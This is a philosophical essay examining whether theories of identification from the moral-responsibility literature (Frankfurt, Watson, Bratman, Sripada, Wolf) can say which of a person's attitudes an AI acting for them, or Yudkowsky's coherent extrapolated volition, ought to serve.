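# Whether theories of identification built for moral responsibility can specify an AI's value target

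## Blame, benefit and authority as three uses of one theory

Philosophical theories of identification try to explain what makes some of a person's motives that person's own, while others merely occur in the person. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette and wishes the want would go away. The smoker has the want, but in some sense it is not the smoker's own. *Identification* is the missing relation between the smoker and the want. Harry Frankfurt began the modern discussion in 1971, and much of it since then has been about free action and moral responsibility. A question that looks much the same arises about what artificial intelligence (AI) should do on someone's behalf. A person wants many things, some of them in conflict, and the system has to act on some of those wants rather than others.

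The philosopher David Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that weeks of accumulated grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had sharpened his replies. His own desires moved him, without compulsion or any strange disturbance, yet he concludes that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Arpaly (2005) discusses the case in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories* and adds that common sense blames the man for his rudeness anyway.

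Suppose the man also has an assistant, human or artificial, who handles his correspondence and has seen his grievances accumulate. This raises three questions about the resentment. Does the outburst reflect on him, so that the friend may think less of him for it? Would he be better off if the friendship ended, as the resentment was leading him to end it? May the assistant act on the resentment, for example by declining the friend's next invitation?

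We can easily add details to the story that make the answers differ. Perhaps the friend has exploited him for years, so a break would do him good even though he disowns the motive behind it. Or perhaps the friendship is the best thing in his life, but the next morning he calmly writes to the assistant to decline the invitation. Most people would think the assistant should then decline it, maybe after checking that he is sure. Neither detail changes how he behaved at the meeting.

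A single theory might still answer all three questions, just as the oldest person in a room is sometimes also the tallest. But we would need some reason to expect the answers to match before using a theory built for one question to answer another.

### Two kinds of responsibility

Debate over theories of identification has separated two questions about blame: whether an act comes from the person's self, and whether the person is really to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to Susan Wolf's book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990). Wolf was criticising what she called Real Self views, on which people are responsible for their behaviour when they can govern it by their will, and govern their will by their values. Other writers call this self the *deep self*, meaning the subset of a person's attitudes that represent the person, so that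 acts expressing them are the person's own. Such views explain fairly well why hypnosis excuses people. Wolf objected that they ignore where the self came from. If a traumatic childhood produced it, she thought, tracing a bad act back to the self is a superficial assessment that falls short of real blame.

Gary Watson, whose 1975 paper "Free Agency" had been Wolf's central example, replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). He granted that there is more to responsibility than connecting an act to a self, but he denied that the connection is superficial. An act that issues from someone's values can show what the person fundamentally cares about and stands for, and people have good reason to mind that. Watson called the sense in which an act reflects on the person who did it *attributability*. He called the sense in which others may make demands on a person, and resent or sanction failure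 to meet them, *accountability*. Because sanctions hurt, accountability raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. If someone grew up in such squalid circumstances that learning to respect a certain standard was overwhelmingly difficult, his cruelty may express exactly who he is, and it may still be unfair to punish him for it. In Levy's summary of Watson in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005), attributability depends on whether the act expresses where the agent stands on questions of value, and accountability depends on whether others can fairly apply sanctions.

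Watson meant these as two kinds of responsibility. *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* points out that later writers have often treated them as the names of rival theories. Attributionists hold that once an act is attributable to someone, nothing more is required for holding that person to account, whatever their upbringing. They may be right, but their opponents disagree. So even within the subject of responsibility, the step from "this attitude is his own" to "others may treat him in this way because of it" is disputed and needs an argument.

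### Benefit, and two kinds of authority

*Benefit* here means what makes a person's life go better for that person, which philosophers also call well-being, welfare or interest. A life can be admirable, or useful to everybody else, without being much good for the person who lives it. A doctor who stays in a besieged city may wholly endorse her decision and lose her health as a result. Theories of well-being disagree about whether she is worse off for staying or whether, given what she cares about, leaving would have been worse for her.

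The literature on identification has an established use of "authority" that differs from the one that matters to an assistant. According to Metapsychology's review of Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, people identify with only some of their thoughts and actions, and those have *agential authority*. An attitude with agential authority settles where the person stands on a matter. *Directive authority*, the sense that matters to an assistant, belongs to something a person does towards somebody else. An instruction, a consent or a refusal has directive authority when it has the standing to settle what someone acting for that person may do.

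The two kinds of authority may diverge for the man who quarrelled with his friend. Suppose that on reflection he values the friendship, and that this judgment is where he stands. The judgment has agential authority, but he hasn't told the assistant about it. By contrast, he does instruct the assistant when he writes a calm note declining the invitation, even if he writes it half-heartedly or wishes he were a more forgiving person.

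The two kinds of authority are easy to confuse because both belong to the idea of governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) begins with a person's claim to run some sphere of her own life, where no one else may exercise power without her authorisation. It then says that she has authority over herself because only she can initiate her actions. When she makes up her mind, she has to treat her own judgment as the one that counts, even if she judges that she should do as someone else advises. An assistant initiates its own acts, so this reason does not obviously give a person authority over them.

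### Coherent extrapolated volition

Of the proposals about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) comes closest to borrowing a theory of identification. It aims to specify the *value target* of a superintelligent machine, meaning the standard by which its designers intend it to rank the outcomes it could bring about. Yudkowsky did not think the machine should simply do what people ask. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but does not help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and *extrapolation* for working out what a person would want under improved conditions, which in Fred's case means knowing one more fact, that the diamond is in box B.

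In the full proposal, the AI would start from what humankind would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were," and had grown up further in one another's company. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted to require less agreement for preventing something than for steering the world towards a particular outcome, although before finishing the essay he decided that such rules probably belong to a later stage. He presented the whole procedure only as a first step, which the AI would use to find out what procedure people would prefer and might then replace entirely.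 Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI alignment, reserves the proposal for builders who are extremely confident that they can give a machine a complicated goal, and advises against it for a first attempt.

Yudkowsky allows little extrapolation between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it," and no friend or politician should claim to be following Fred's deeper wishes over his protest. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for cases such as parents and children. He also does not extend the rule to a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it after Fred orders it to stop arguing. He thinks that genie has effectively killed Fred. So Fred's refusal has directive authority over his friends, but Yudkowsky's two examples support different answers about how much it has over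 a very powerful machine.

### Why the proposal invites a theory of identification

In the example of the boxes, adding knowledge and faster thinking doesn't raise the question of which wants are Fred's own, because everyone takes it for granted that he wants the diamond. The clause about the people we wished we were does raise it, and Yudkowsky explains that clause with a story in which Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but in fact he hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he ever had it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

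We could work out what Fred would think if he hated less, but we could equally work out what he would think if his moral beliefs were weaker. The Fred with weaker moral beliefs might go through with the killing and be embarrassed that he had hesitated. Each version of Fred would be glad to have lost what the other kept, so later approval cannot decide between them. The reason to prefer the gentler Fred is that the actual Fred wishes to be free of hatred, while nothing in the story suggests that he wishes to be free of scruples. But the wish and the hatred are both states of Fred's mind, and the hatred may well be stronger. Letting the wish decide what happens to the hatred gives the wish a standing that the hatred lacks, and a theory of identification is an account of that standing.

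Yudkowsky's remark that "we may want things we don't want to want" is very close to Frankfurt's early view that a desire is one's own if one wants to be moved by it. Watson's alternative looks to a person's judgments about what is worth doing. A second opening for such theories comes later in the same formula, where Yudkowsky asks that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated." In practice, the machine checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it works out what the volition favours. The Arbital page replaces the clause with greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. It acknowledges that this raises questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts," but leaves them open.

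Questions about authority are still open. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), on AI systems that influence what their users come to want, describes preferences as layered and finds it unclear which layer should have authority. *Recommended Selves* (2026) uses Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires to discuss algorithmic filtering, and holds that such desires make up the person one really is even when they fail to direct the will.

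### The transfer argument

Anyone who fills the gap in Yudkowsky's proposal with a ready-made theory of identification relies on an argument like this one, where T stands for whichever theory it is:

1. T selects the attitudes that are a person's own.
2. An AI acting for a person should serve what is that person's own.
3. So an AI acting for a person should serve what T selects.

The argument is valid if "own" means the same in both premises, but it may not. In a variant of the quarrel example, the man endorses his resentment. He has nursed the grudge for years and is rather proud of it. The grudge is then his own in the sense that matters for attributability, which is why it counts against him. It does not follow that satisfying it would benefit him, or that his assistant may cancel his friend's invitations unasked.

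Arpaly gives a more general reason for suspicion. People who own houses sometimes say they don't really have a home, perhaps because they travel too much, live with hostile people or miss a different place. Nobody would look for a single property of homelessness that they all share. She argues that remarks such as "that wasn't really me" may be just as mixed when they are neither literal claims about identity nor pleas to escape blame. Her main thesis is that many theories descended from Frankfurt have no "clear, transparent relevance" even to moral responsibility, let alone to applied ethics. She accepts that a connection might exist, but thinks that anyone who asserts one needs to argue for it. Writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* raises a similar doubt. Bratman explains self-government, identification and valuing with one kind of mental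 state, a policy about how much weight to give various considerations when deliberating. The reviewer suspects that several different structures, whose roles may overlap, are at work.

A defender of the transfer argument can reply by giving "own" one meaning throughout. If it means what reflects on the person, the first premise is the claim that many of these theories were built to support, but the second needs a defence, since it is not obvious why an assistant should promote whatever its employer could rightly be judged for. If it means what is good for the person, the second premise looks reasonable, at least where the assistant's job is to look after someone's interests. But the first premise then becomes a claim about well-being, and the usual evidence for theories of identification, which comes from cases of addiction, hypnosis and inner conflict, was not collected to test it. If "own"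 means what the person has directed, the second premise is close to a truism, because an assistant who ignores a person's instructions and refusals is hardly acting on that person's behalf. The difficulty then lies entirely in the first premise, because T sorts motives by their relation to the person who has them, and its defender would have to show that the same sorting identifies what the person has told someone else to do.

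## How each theory picks out a person's own attitudes

Several theories could serve as T in the transfer argument, and they can select quite different attitudes in the same person. Each applies a test to a person's motives and keeps those that pass. Philosophers devised these tests with particular cases in mind, and a test that works well for a drug addict may not help much with a dictator.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

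Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" starts from *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something or not to do it. People also have desires about their desires. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take any. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves the person to act. On this *hierarchical theory*, a first-order desire is a person's own if the person has a second-order volition in its favour. Similar ideas appear in David Lewis's and Peter Railton's theories of value.

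Frankfurt applies the rule to several drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He still wants the drug, since otherwise, as Rostbøll points out, he wouldn't be an addict. But he also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on that desire. So the desire to refrain is his own and the craving is not, even if the craving is stronger and he ends up taking the drug. Another addict is a *wanton*, Frankfurt's word for a creature with no second-order volitions. He thinks that nonhuman animals and small children are all wantons. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, and he may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on, so the rule picks out neither as his own.

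The willing addict likes being addicted and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade, so the rule selects the craving. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, explains that Frankfurt holds this addict morally responsible for taking the drug, because he acts freely, but denies that he has free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on. The craving would have moved him whether he liked it or not. So even in the founding article, a motive can be someone's own, and he can be responsible for acting on it, without his will being free.

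The rule also depends on what a first-order desire is, and readers have differed about that. Scanlon long assumed that Frankfurt's unwilling addict still sees the drug's pleasure and relief from pain as reasons to take it, although he judges that they are not good reasons. Scanlon later came to think that he had misread the example, and that the addict may feel a powerful urge without seeing any reason to give in to it. If desires are mere urges, any claim they have on a person must come from his higher-order attitudes towards them. Scanlon thinks that most of what we ordinarily call desires are not mere urges. When he wants a second piece of chocolate cake, its taste already seems to him to be a reason for eating it. First-order desires would then already include some of what Frankfurt expects higher-order attitudes to provide.

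### Why a higher-order desire should speak for anyone

Frankfurt's rule gives priority to the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving, but that wish is also just something he finds in himself, perhaps picked up from a frightening poster. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that higher-order desires are only further desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn. If identifying with a second-order volition takes a third-order one, the same question arises about the third, and so on without end. If we stop at the second level, we need a reason for stopping there. A person might have several second-order volitions and not care which prevailed, which would make him a wanton one level up.

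Watson also worries about where higher-order attitudes come from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens from infancy to like their place in life. Watson suggests that these citizens might well have effective second-order volitions, and that we would still hesitate to call them free.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question about them. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's objection that this doesn't help if it merely forbids moving to a higher level.

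Frankfurt's 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness" gives a better answer, using an analogy with arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the result could go on checking forever. At some point he decides to stop because he expects that any further check would give the same answer, so his stopping isn't arbitrary even though he hasn't done those checks. Frankfurt argues that a person can end the ascent through higher orders in the same way, by making a decision, and Scanlon stresses that the person makes it for a reason.

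In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) doubts that the analogy carries over to conflicts between desires. Someone torn between two desires doesn't seem to need a forecast about further checks to embrace one and reject the other. Holton also points out that such decisions could be circular, since a person could favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each rejected desire is out for good, the order of the decisions determines which one survives. That is awkward for Frankfurt, who thinks that such decisions make people *wholehearted*, meaning no longer divided about which side they are on.

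In "The Faintest Passion" (1992) Frankfurt relied instead on *satisfaction*. A person is satisfied with a higher-order desire when they have no tendency to change it, and this is because they have some understanding of their own state of mind, not because they have never thought about it. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, state the resulting rule. A desire is a person's own if they want it to lead all the way to action and have no still higher-order aversion to wanting that. This stops the regress because the absence of an objection is not a further attitude that must itself be shown to be the person's own. But a higher-order desire that meets no objection might still be arbitrary or have little to do with what the person values. The citizens in Huxley's *Brave New World*, for example, are presumably satisfied with their higher-order desires. Sayre-McCord and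 Smith report that many philosophers have found Frankfurt's reply insufficient because satisfaction allows for such arbitrary or unrelated desires.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, a pair of lectures from 2004, Frankfurt (2005) holds that what counts is our present effort to define and manage ourselves, not how we came to be as we are. He even allows that blind chance might produce the inner harmony that, in his view, constitutes free will.

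In 1971, Frankfurt required a second-order volition in favour of a desire for it to count as the person's own. In the 2004 lectures, he describes identification with the contents of one's own mind as "simply the default condition," and a person who accepts his motives with weary resignation identifies with them just as much as one who approves of them. Holton accordingly reads identification as acceptance, which requires neither approval nor caring. A desire is now the person's own unless he rejects it, and Frankfurt calls rejected desires outlaws. His example is a father's sudden desire to kill a son he loves, which fills the father with revulsion. Frankfurt holds that this desire gives the father no reason to shoot, not even a weak one outweighed by his love.

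The change also affects how the theory treats ordinary people. A smoker who gave up trying to quit years ago and now shrugs at his craving seems to have no positive wish for the craving to move him. The original rule may well exclude it for that reason, whereas the later rule counts it as his own.

In between, Frankfurt explored a much more demanding rule, which Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, traces through several essays. Under this rule, the motives internal to a person are the ones essential to his will. They show up in what he cannot bring himself to do, where he endorses this inability and could not bring himself to try to change it. Frankfurt's example is Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands. His love for each is part of what he is, so whichever he gives up, he betrays himself, and in a sense the man he was no longer exists. Velleman does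 not believe that people have such essences. He thinks that when people in a crisis say they no longer know who they are, their picture of themselves has broken down, but nobody doubts that they are still the same people.

### Judging something worth doing

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) proposes a different test, based on the distinction between wanting something and valuing it, that is, thinking it good or worthwhile. On his *valuational theory*, a person's own motives are those that fit these judgments of worth. To explain the distinction, he borrows a model from decision theory in which an agent assigns a value to each possible state of affairs, weights the values by how likely each action is to bring those states about, and performs the action with the highest total. For Hume, reason does the calculating but does not assign the values. Watson sides with Plato, for whom the rational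 part of the soul also assigns the values and is itself a source of motivation.

Watson's best-known examples are a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player gives his opponent's injury no positive value at all, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Watson thinks such cases are rare but needn't be momentary. A man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil may see no value in acting on them, even though they never leave him. A celibate who has chosen abstinence as the more fulfilling life is different, because he can admit that he is giving up something of value.

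People much more often want something they do value, but want it out of proportion to its value. Watson's rule can therefore exclude a desire altogether, as with the urge at the bath, or admit it and rank it below something else. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt came to draw a similar line in 1987 between conflicts over priority, in which all the desires remain the person's own, and conflicts that end with one desire becoming an outlaw.

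Watson's test depends on where a want comes from, or what role it plays among the person's other desires and aims, and not just on what the person wants. Two people may both want to eat, one because he is hungry and the other because she thinks she ought to keep her strength up. The test doesn't exclude all appetites. Most people value a good meal, partly because they get hungry. An appetite can also give someone a lesser sort of reason, because leaving it unsatisfied is unpleasant. But Watson says this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would.

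Valuing avoids the regress in its original form, because a judgment of worth is not another desire about desires. Watson thinks people who deliberate mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and only occasionally which of their desires they want to act on.

But in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) he later conceded a problem with his own rule, which is that judging something good is not the same as valuing it. A person can fail to identify with her own considered judgments, and she can fully embrace something she does not judge best, because it is fun or thrilling and she loves doing it. For example, a mountaineer might agree that she ought to stay at home with her family but set off for the mountains without regret, and it would be strange to say that her love of climbing overpowered her.

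*Demystifying the Deep Self View*, a defence of this family of theories, explains why the concession matters. Supporters of these theories have usually looked for a kind of mental state that is always internal to the person, so that nobody could be alienated from any state of that kind. If that is the aim, one person alienated from her judgments is enough to rule out judgments, just as one person indifferent to his second-order volitions is enough to rule out second-order volitions.

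### Policies and cares

Bratman keeps the higher-order attitude but replaces the desire with something more like a plan. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his proposal, a desire is a person's own when she has a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing a reason. The man who quarrelled with his friend might still feel resentment, and it might slip out in conversation, but he might have a policy of giving it no weight when he decides how to treat people.

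A policy has a claim to represent a person's point of view because it coordinates her plans over time, such as a plan she makes in March and carries out in October. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this type start from the thought that agents persist through time, so an agent's point of view can't be just her state of mind at the moment. This is a more promising answer to the regress than Frankfurt's early ones because the policy's authority doesn't depend on its being at a higher level, so there is no pressure to look for a level above it.

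Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a dilemma for Bratman. If someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one, they doubt that going along with the pretence makes the desire her own in any important sense. If she can't, having the policy seems to amount to judging that the desire is a reason, and Bratman's theory becomes the same as Watson's. Bratman's position is stronger when judgment doesn't settle what to choose. Scanlon mentions a person who has good reason to pursue any one of several careers and simply adopts one. She then has reasons she didn't have before, although she never judged that career better than the others. Such a commitment seems to be as much her own as any of her opinions about what is good.

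In "Self-Expression" (2016), Chandra Sripada argues that the self consists of a person's *cares*, without requiring the person to endorse or plan anything. He complained that earlier theories made the self too rationalistic. Caring, on his view, is a pattern of motives, feelings, judgments and commitment. A parent who cares about her daughter wants to take her to football practice, worries when she is late home, sees her needs as reasons, and would be dismayed to find that she herself had stopped minding. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* quotes Sripada as saying that the states that make up a deep self "robustly and globally shape action," which he takes to be a substantive claim about human psychology. Since a person can care about things that conflict, both cares can belong to the self even if the conflict is never resolved, so Agamemnon could remain torn without any threat to his existence.

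Frankfurt's lectures help show how caring differs from his own notion of identification. We may want to flick away a crumb and be content for that desire to move us. But we don't care about flicking it away, because it would make no difference to us if the desire vanished. When we care about something, we want to go on wanting it. The unwilling addict would be delighted if his craving disappeared, so Sripada's test can also distinguish his craving from caring.

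The rules can disagree about the same person. Suppose a father of two small children loves riding his motorcycle. He judges that he ought to sell it but hasn't, and he is happy for his love of riding to get him out of bed on Saturday mornings. He has never settled how much weight that love should have in his plans, but he would be sorry to lose it. Frankfurt's and Sripada's rules both select his desire to ride. Bratman's does not select it yet, because he has no policy about it. Under Watson's original rule, riding has some value for him, but selling the motorcycle ranks higher. An assistant ordered to serve the man's own attitudes would get conflicting lists of them from these rules, whether or not the order was sensible.

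Sayre-McCord and Smith's own proposal is further from endorsement than any of these. They suggest that a belief or desire is a person's own when it is *robust*, meaning stable under new experience, information and reflection. If a mother would stay confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee whatever she heard, that belief is characteristic of her, even if it is wishful thinking. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink not to move her, and the desire may still be a central part of who she is, so it would be disingenuous to disown it. The unwilling addict's craving is probably his own too by this test, if years of effort have not shifted it. Sayre-McCord and Smith do not think this refutes Frankfurt. His theory may be a good account of what people willingly own, which is not always what others could accurately identify them with.

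### Sanity and the dictator's son

None of these tests depends on whether a person's values are good or, as Wolf complained, on where they came from. Her essay "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987) gives the example of JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. JoJo spends his days at his father's side, takes him as a model, and grows up with much the same values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically answers yes.

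JoJo seems to pass every test so far. He wants his cruel desires to move him, he is satisfied with wanting this, and he thinks his way of life worth living. We can easily suppose that he also has cruel policies and cares about his power. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with them. She adds a requirement of *sanity*, in a special sense modelled on the legal one, which is the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

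The sanity requirement could apply either to a person's attitudes or to the person. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* lists it as a further condition on the attitudes that make up the deep self, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia places Wolf among philosophers who require a person to be able to respond to the reasons there are. The difference may not matter for blame, since JoJo is excused on both readings, but it matters more for listing the attitudes that are his own. If sanity is a condition on the attitudes, the list excludes much of what he values, and there may be little left. If it is a separate condition on the person, the list includes his many cruel values, and something other than a theory of identification has to explain why nobody should help him act on them. The second reading seems more natural, because JoJo's cruel values are still his own.

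### How a motive meshes with the selected attitudes

Knowing which attitudes a theory selects is not enough to know which actions express them. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* calls the required relation between those attitudes and the motive a person acts on *mesh*, and distinguishes two accounts of it. Many theorists take the relation to be causal: the motive meshes if the selected attitudes helped to produce it, as when a parent's caring about her daughter produces the desire to drive her to practice. Neil Levy objected in 2011 that causal dependence is not enough for expression. The man in the quarrel, for instance, might value the friendship so much that the thought of losing it makes him panic and insult his friend. His valuing the friendship would help cause the insult, but the insult would hardly express it.

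Sripada and David Shoemaker responded by looking instead for "content harmony", which requires the content of the motive to be congruent, in some sense, with the content of the selected attitude. The wish to wound a friend is not congruent with valuing the friendship, so the insult does not mesh with that attitude, whatever caused it.

The two accounts can also disagree in the other direction, as they do about the willing addict. His craving has exactly the content he wants it to have, so harmony is complete. But the addiction produced the craving, and would have produced it even if he had hated having it. On a strict causal account, therefore, his taking the drug does not express his higher-order attitude. Frankfurt's later view is closer to harmony, because he thinks that when we accept a motive, its force becomes our own, wherever the motive came from. Watson's view is harder to place,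 because he mentions both the source of a want and its role in the person's system of ends.

The choice between these accounts matters if we want to use a deep self as a value target. Most of the outcomes an AI could bring about are not the person's own actions, and nothing in the person's mind need have caused them. If the man has told his assistant nothing, his valuing the friendship plays no part in causing the assistant to accept an invitation, but we can still ask whether accepting it accords with what he values. Only some form of harmony lets us compare outcomes in this way. However, harmony is a much vaguer relation than causation. Apologising tonight and leaving the friend in peace for a week may both be in harmony with valuing the friendship.

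### What the theories were meant to explain

Philosophers built some of these theories to explain blame, but critics of the transfer argument would have a stronger case if that were true of all of them. Wolf's subject is clearly moral responsibility. Sripada calls his account a theory of moral responsibility in his article's subtitle, but he expects deep selves to help explain much else, including reasons for action, happiness and weakness of will. Watson opens his 1975 article by promising a distinction that is crucial to free action and to an adequate conception of human motivation and responsibility. Sayre-McCord and Smith think he was also, at least in part, explaining what it is to value something.

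Frankfurt's case is the most complicated. His 1971 article is about what distinguishes persons from other creatures and what it is for a person's will to be free. Greenspan notes that this account of free will complements his separate argument about blame, against the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Sayre-McCord and Smith say he aimed to explain freedom or autonomy, and that he later denied that the concept of a desire of one's own can help explain what it is to value something. Scanlon found that over twenty-five years the emphasis of Frankfurt's articles moved from the conditions of moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health, in which wholeheartedness is desirable in itself, whatever its bearing on freedom or blame. Frankfurt's 2004 lectures fit this description. They discuss taking responsibility for one's character, but they treat self-acceptance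 mainly as a way to restore the unity that self-consciousness disrupts.

Bratman set out to explain autonomy, or self-government, and valuing. In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman requires only that a person would approve of her motive to some small degree on reflection. Gorman argues that the older theories wrongly excuse people who act from weakness of will, but directs this objection only at theories offered as accounts of responsibility, not at those that offer similar conditions for autonomy, self-governance or intentional action.

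So the complaint that these theories are about blame has some force against Wolf and Sripada, less against Watson, and little against Bratman or the later Frankfurt. Self-government also seems closer than blame to what an assistant needs to know about, though none of these philosophers set out to say what one person may do for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which treats Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman together as theorists of self-government, observes that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so may act wrongly without being to blame. JoJo may be like this. If so, he is a counterexample to the view that acting on one's own values is enough for blame, but not to the view that it is enough for self-government.

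## Responsibility for acts that a person disowns

Philosophers disagree about whether JoJo, who endorses his cruelty, is to blame for it. Hardly anyone doubts that the man who quarrelled with his friend is to blame for being rude, even though he disowns the resentment that made him so. Cases like his are common, but they should be unusual if blame depends on identification. People who lose their temper, cheat on their spouses or put off their work often say that they don't know what got into them. Arpaly points out that we usually know what they mean and blame them anyway.

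A theory can avoid the problem by making no claim about blame, as the later Frankfurt's does. Arpaly points out that even the early Frankfurt did not intend to excuse a lecturer who reads a novel even though she wants to act on her desire to prepare her class. The philosopher Laura Ekstrom sets a high standard for autonomous action: the agent has critically evaluated her motive, nobody coerced her into it, and it coheres with her other attitudes. She admits this standard would be far too restrictive as a theory of responsibility. Arpaly adds that it would probably excuse the divided hero of *Crime and Punishment* for murder. Still, many of these philosophers think identification has something to do with responsibility, so they need to explain cases like the quarrel.

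### A duty to keep watch

Velleman does not deny that the man in the quarrel is responsible. In a footnote that Arpaly discusses, he suggests that people have a duty to watch for intentions they have never considered and keep them in check. On this account, the man is to blame for failing to watch his resentment, and only indirectly for the insults. That failure was his own doing, so the blame still rests on something he did autonomously.

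In some cases, the person is plausibly guilty of negligence. He may know, for example, that a large espresso or a missed dose of lithium makes him irritable, take no care to avoid either, and then shout at a friend. But we often also blame people who neglected nothing, as in other cases Arpaly describes. A person who has never had a violent urge may already be screaming before he notices that he has one. Someone else may know she has a temper, take every precaution, and still lose control.

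A defender could say that such people must have neglected their characters at some earlier time. Arpaly replies that this assumes people have more control over their own characters than most parents have over their children's. She does find an example in a satirical novel by Christopher Buckley, in which Mr Tucker takes a White House job knowing that it will turn him into a jerk, and it does. But people rarely choose a school, a job or a spouse knowing what it will do to their characters, and weak self-control depends a great deal on upbringing.

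Arpaly's most telling cases involve motives that are bad in themselves. If you eat my chocolate and explain that you haven't eaten for 24 hours, I may well excuse you, but a sadist can't excuse himself by explaining that he hasn't seen anyone in pain for 24 hours. Arpaly thinks he is to blame for acting on such a motive at all, even if he has done everything in his power to get rid of it. She says much the same about a person who feels disgust at people of another race, hates this about herself and tries hard to control it. This person is far better than a wholehearted racist, but Arpaly shares her belief that she could be a better person.

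Arpaly grants that blaming such a person is often cruel or counterproductive. Someone can be blameworthy even when it isn't right to blame her. Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability allows another kind of leniency, because it may be unfair to sanction her for a reaction that still reflects on her. But neither kind of leniency helps a theory of identification, which is supposed to explain when an act reflects on someone. Her act seems to reflect on her even though she completely rejects its motive.

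More modestly, identification may explain why people are responsible for anything at all while dogs are not, since only people take sides among their own motives. Arpaly offers a simpler explanation. A dog that destroys a child's favourite toy dinosaur does not understand "mine", "favourite" or "dinosaur", so it cannot respond to the reasons for leaving the toy alone. Even if she is wrong, this connection between identification and responsibility would not help us choose among one person's motives, because it would establish only that the man in the quarrel is a responsible agent, which was not in dispute.

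### Praise for acting against one's own judgment

A failure to keep watch cannot earn anyone praise. Arpaly changes the story of the quarrel so that the friend has been behaving worse and worse, and the man has played this down. When the man's accumulated grievances finally make him break off the friendship, the break may be an important moral step. We might say "good for you", even though it surprised him and he thinks he should have done it long ago, and with more dignity.

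Huckleberry Finn is the best-known case of this kind. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has grown up among people who accept slavery, and he travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from it. Huck firmly believes that he ought to turn Jim in but finds that he can't. According to Radoilska's *Autonomy and Responsibility* (2022), Arpaly holds that Huck deserves praise and is by no means irrational, because people who act against their better judgment may be responding to moral reasons without realising it. Philosophers call this *inverse akrasia*, from the Greek word for weakness of will. Huck does lack self-control, but his action may represent what he truly cares about better than the judgment he fails to follow.

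Watson's original rule gives priority to Huck's judgment that he should turn Jim in, so it seems to leave Huck's best act unexplained. Sripada's rule handles Huck's case better, since Huck plausibly cares about Jim whatever he believes about his duty. However, Sripada's rule has trouble with the woman who hates her own racial disgust. She would be delighted if the disgust disappeared, so it is not one of her cares, but the disgust still seems to count against her.

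### Self-government and responsibility apart

These cases suggest that people can be responsible for acts in which they do not govern themselves. Marina Oshana argued in 2002 that people can also govern themselves without being responsible. In Radoilska's account of Oshana's view, a submissive person, who lets others direct his life, is not autonomous, but others can hold him responsible for what he does if he can take part in social life and understand moral criticism. On this view, governing one's own life requires only instrumental rationality, which includes avoiding inconsistent plans, finding means to one's ends, and revising or dropping those ends. Responsibility requires the ability to understand moral considerations as reasons, even if one ignores them, and a person could run his life well without that ability.

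McKenna reaches a similar result in *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency* (2005), where he treats autonomy as self-rule. He argues that autonomy requires less knowledge than responsibility but more control. A person may therefore be autonomous without knowing enough to be responsible, or responsible without having enough control to be autonomous, so neither is necessary for the other.

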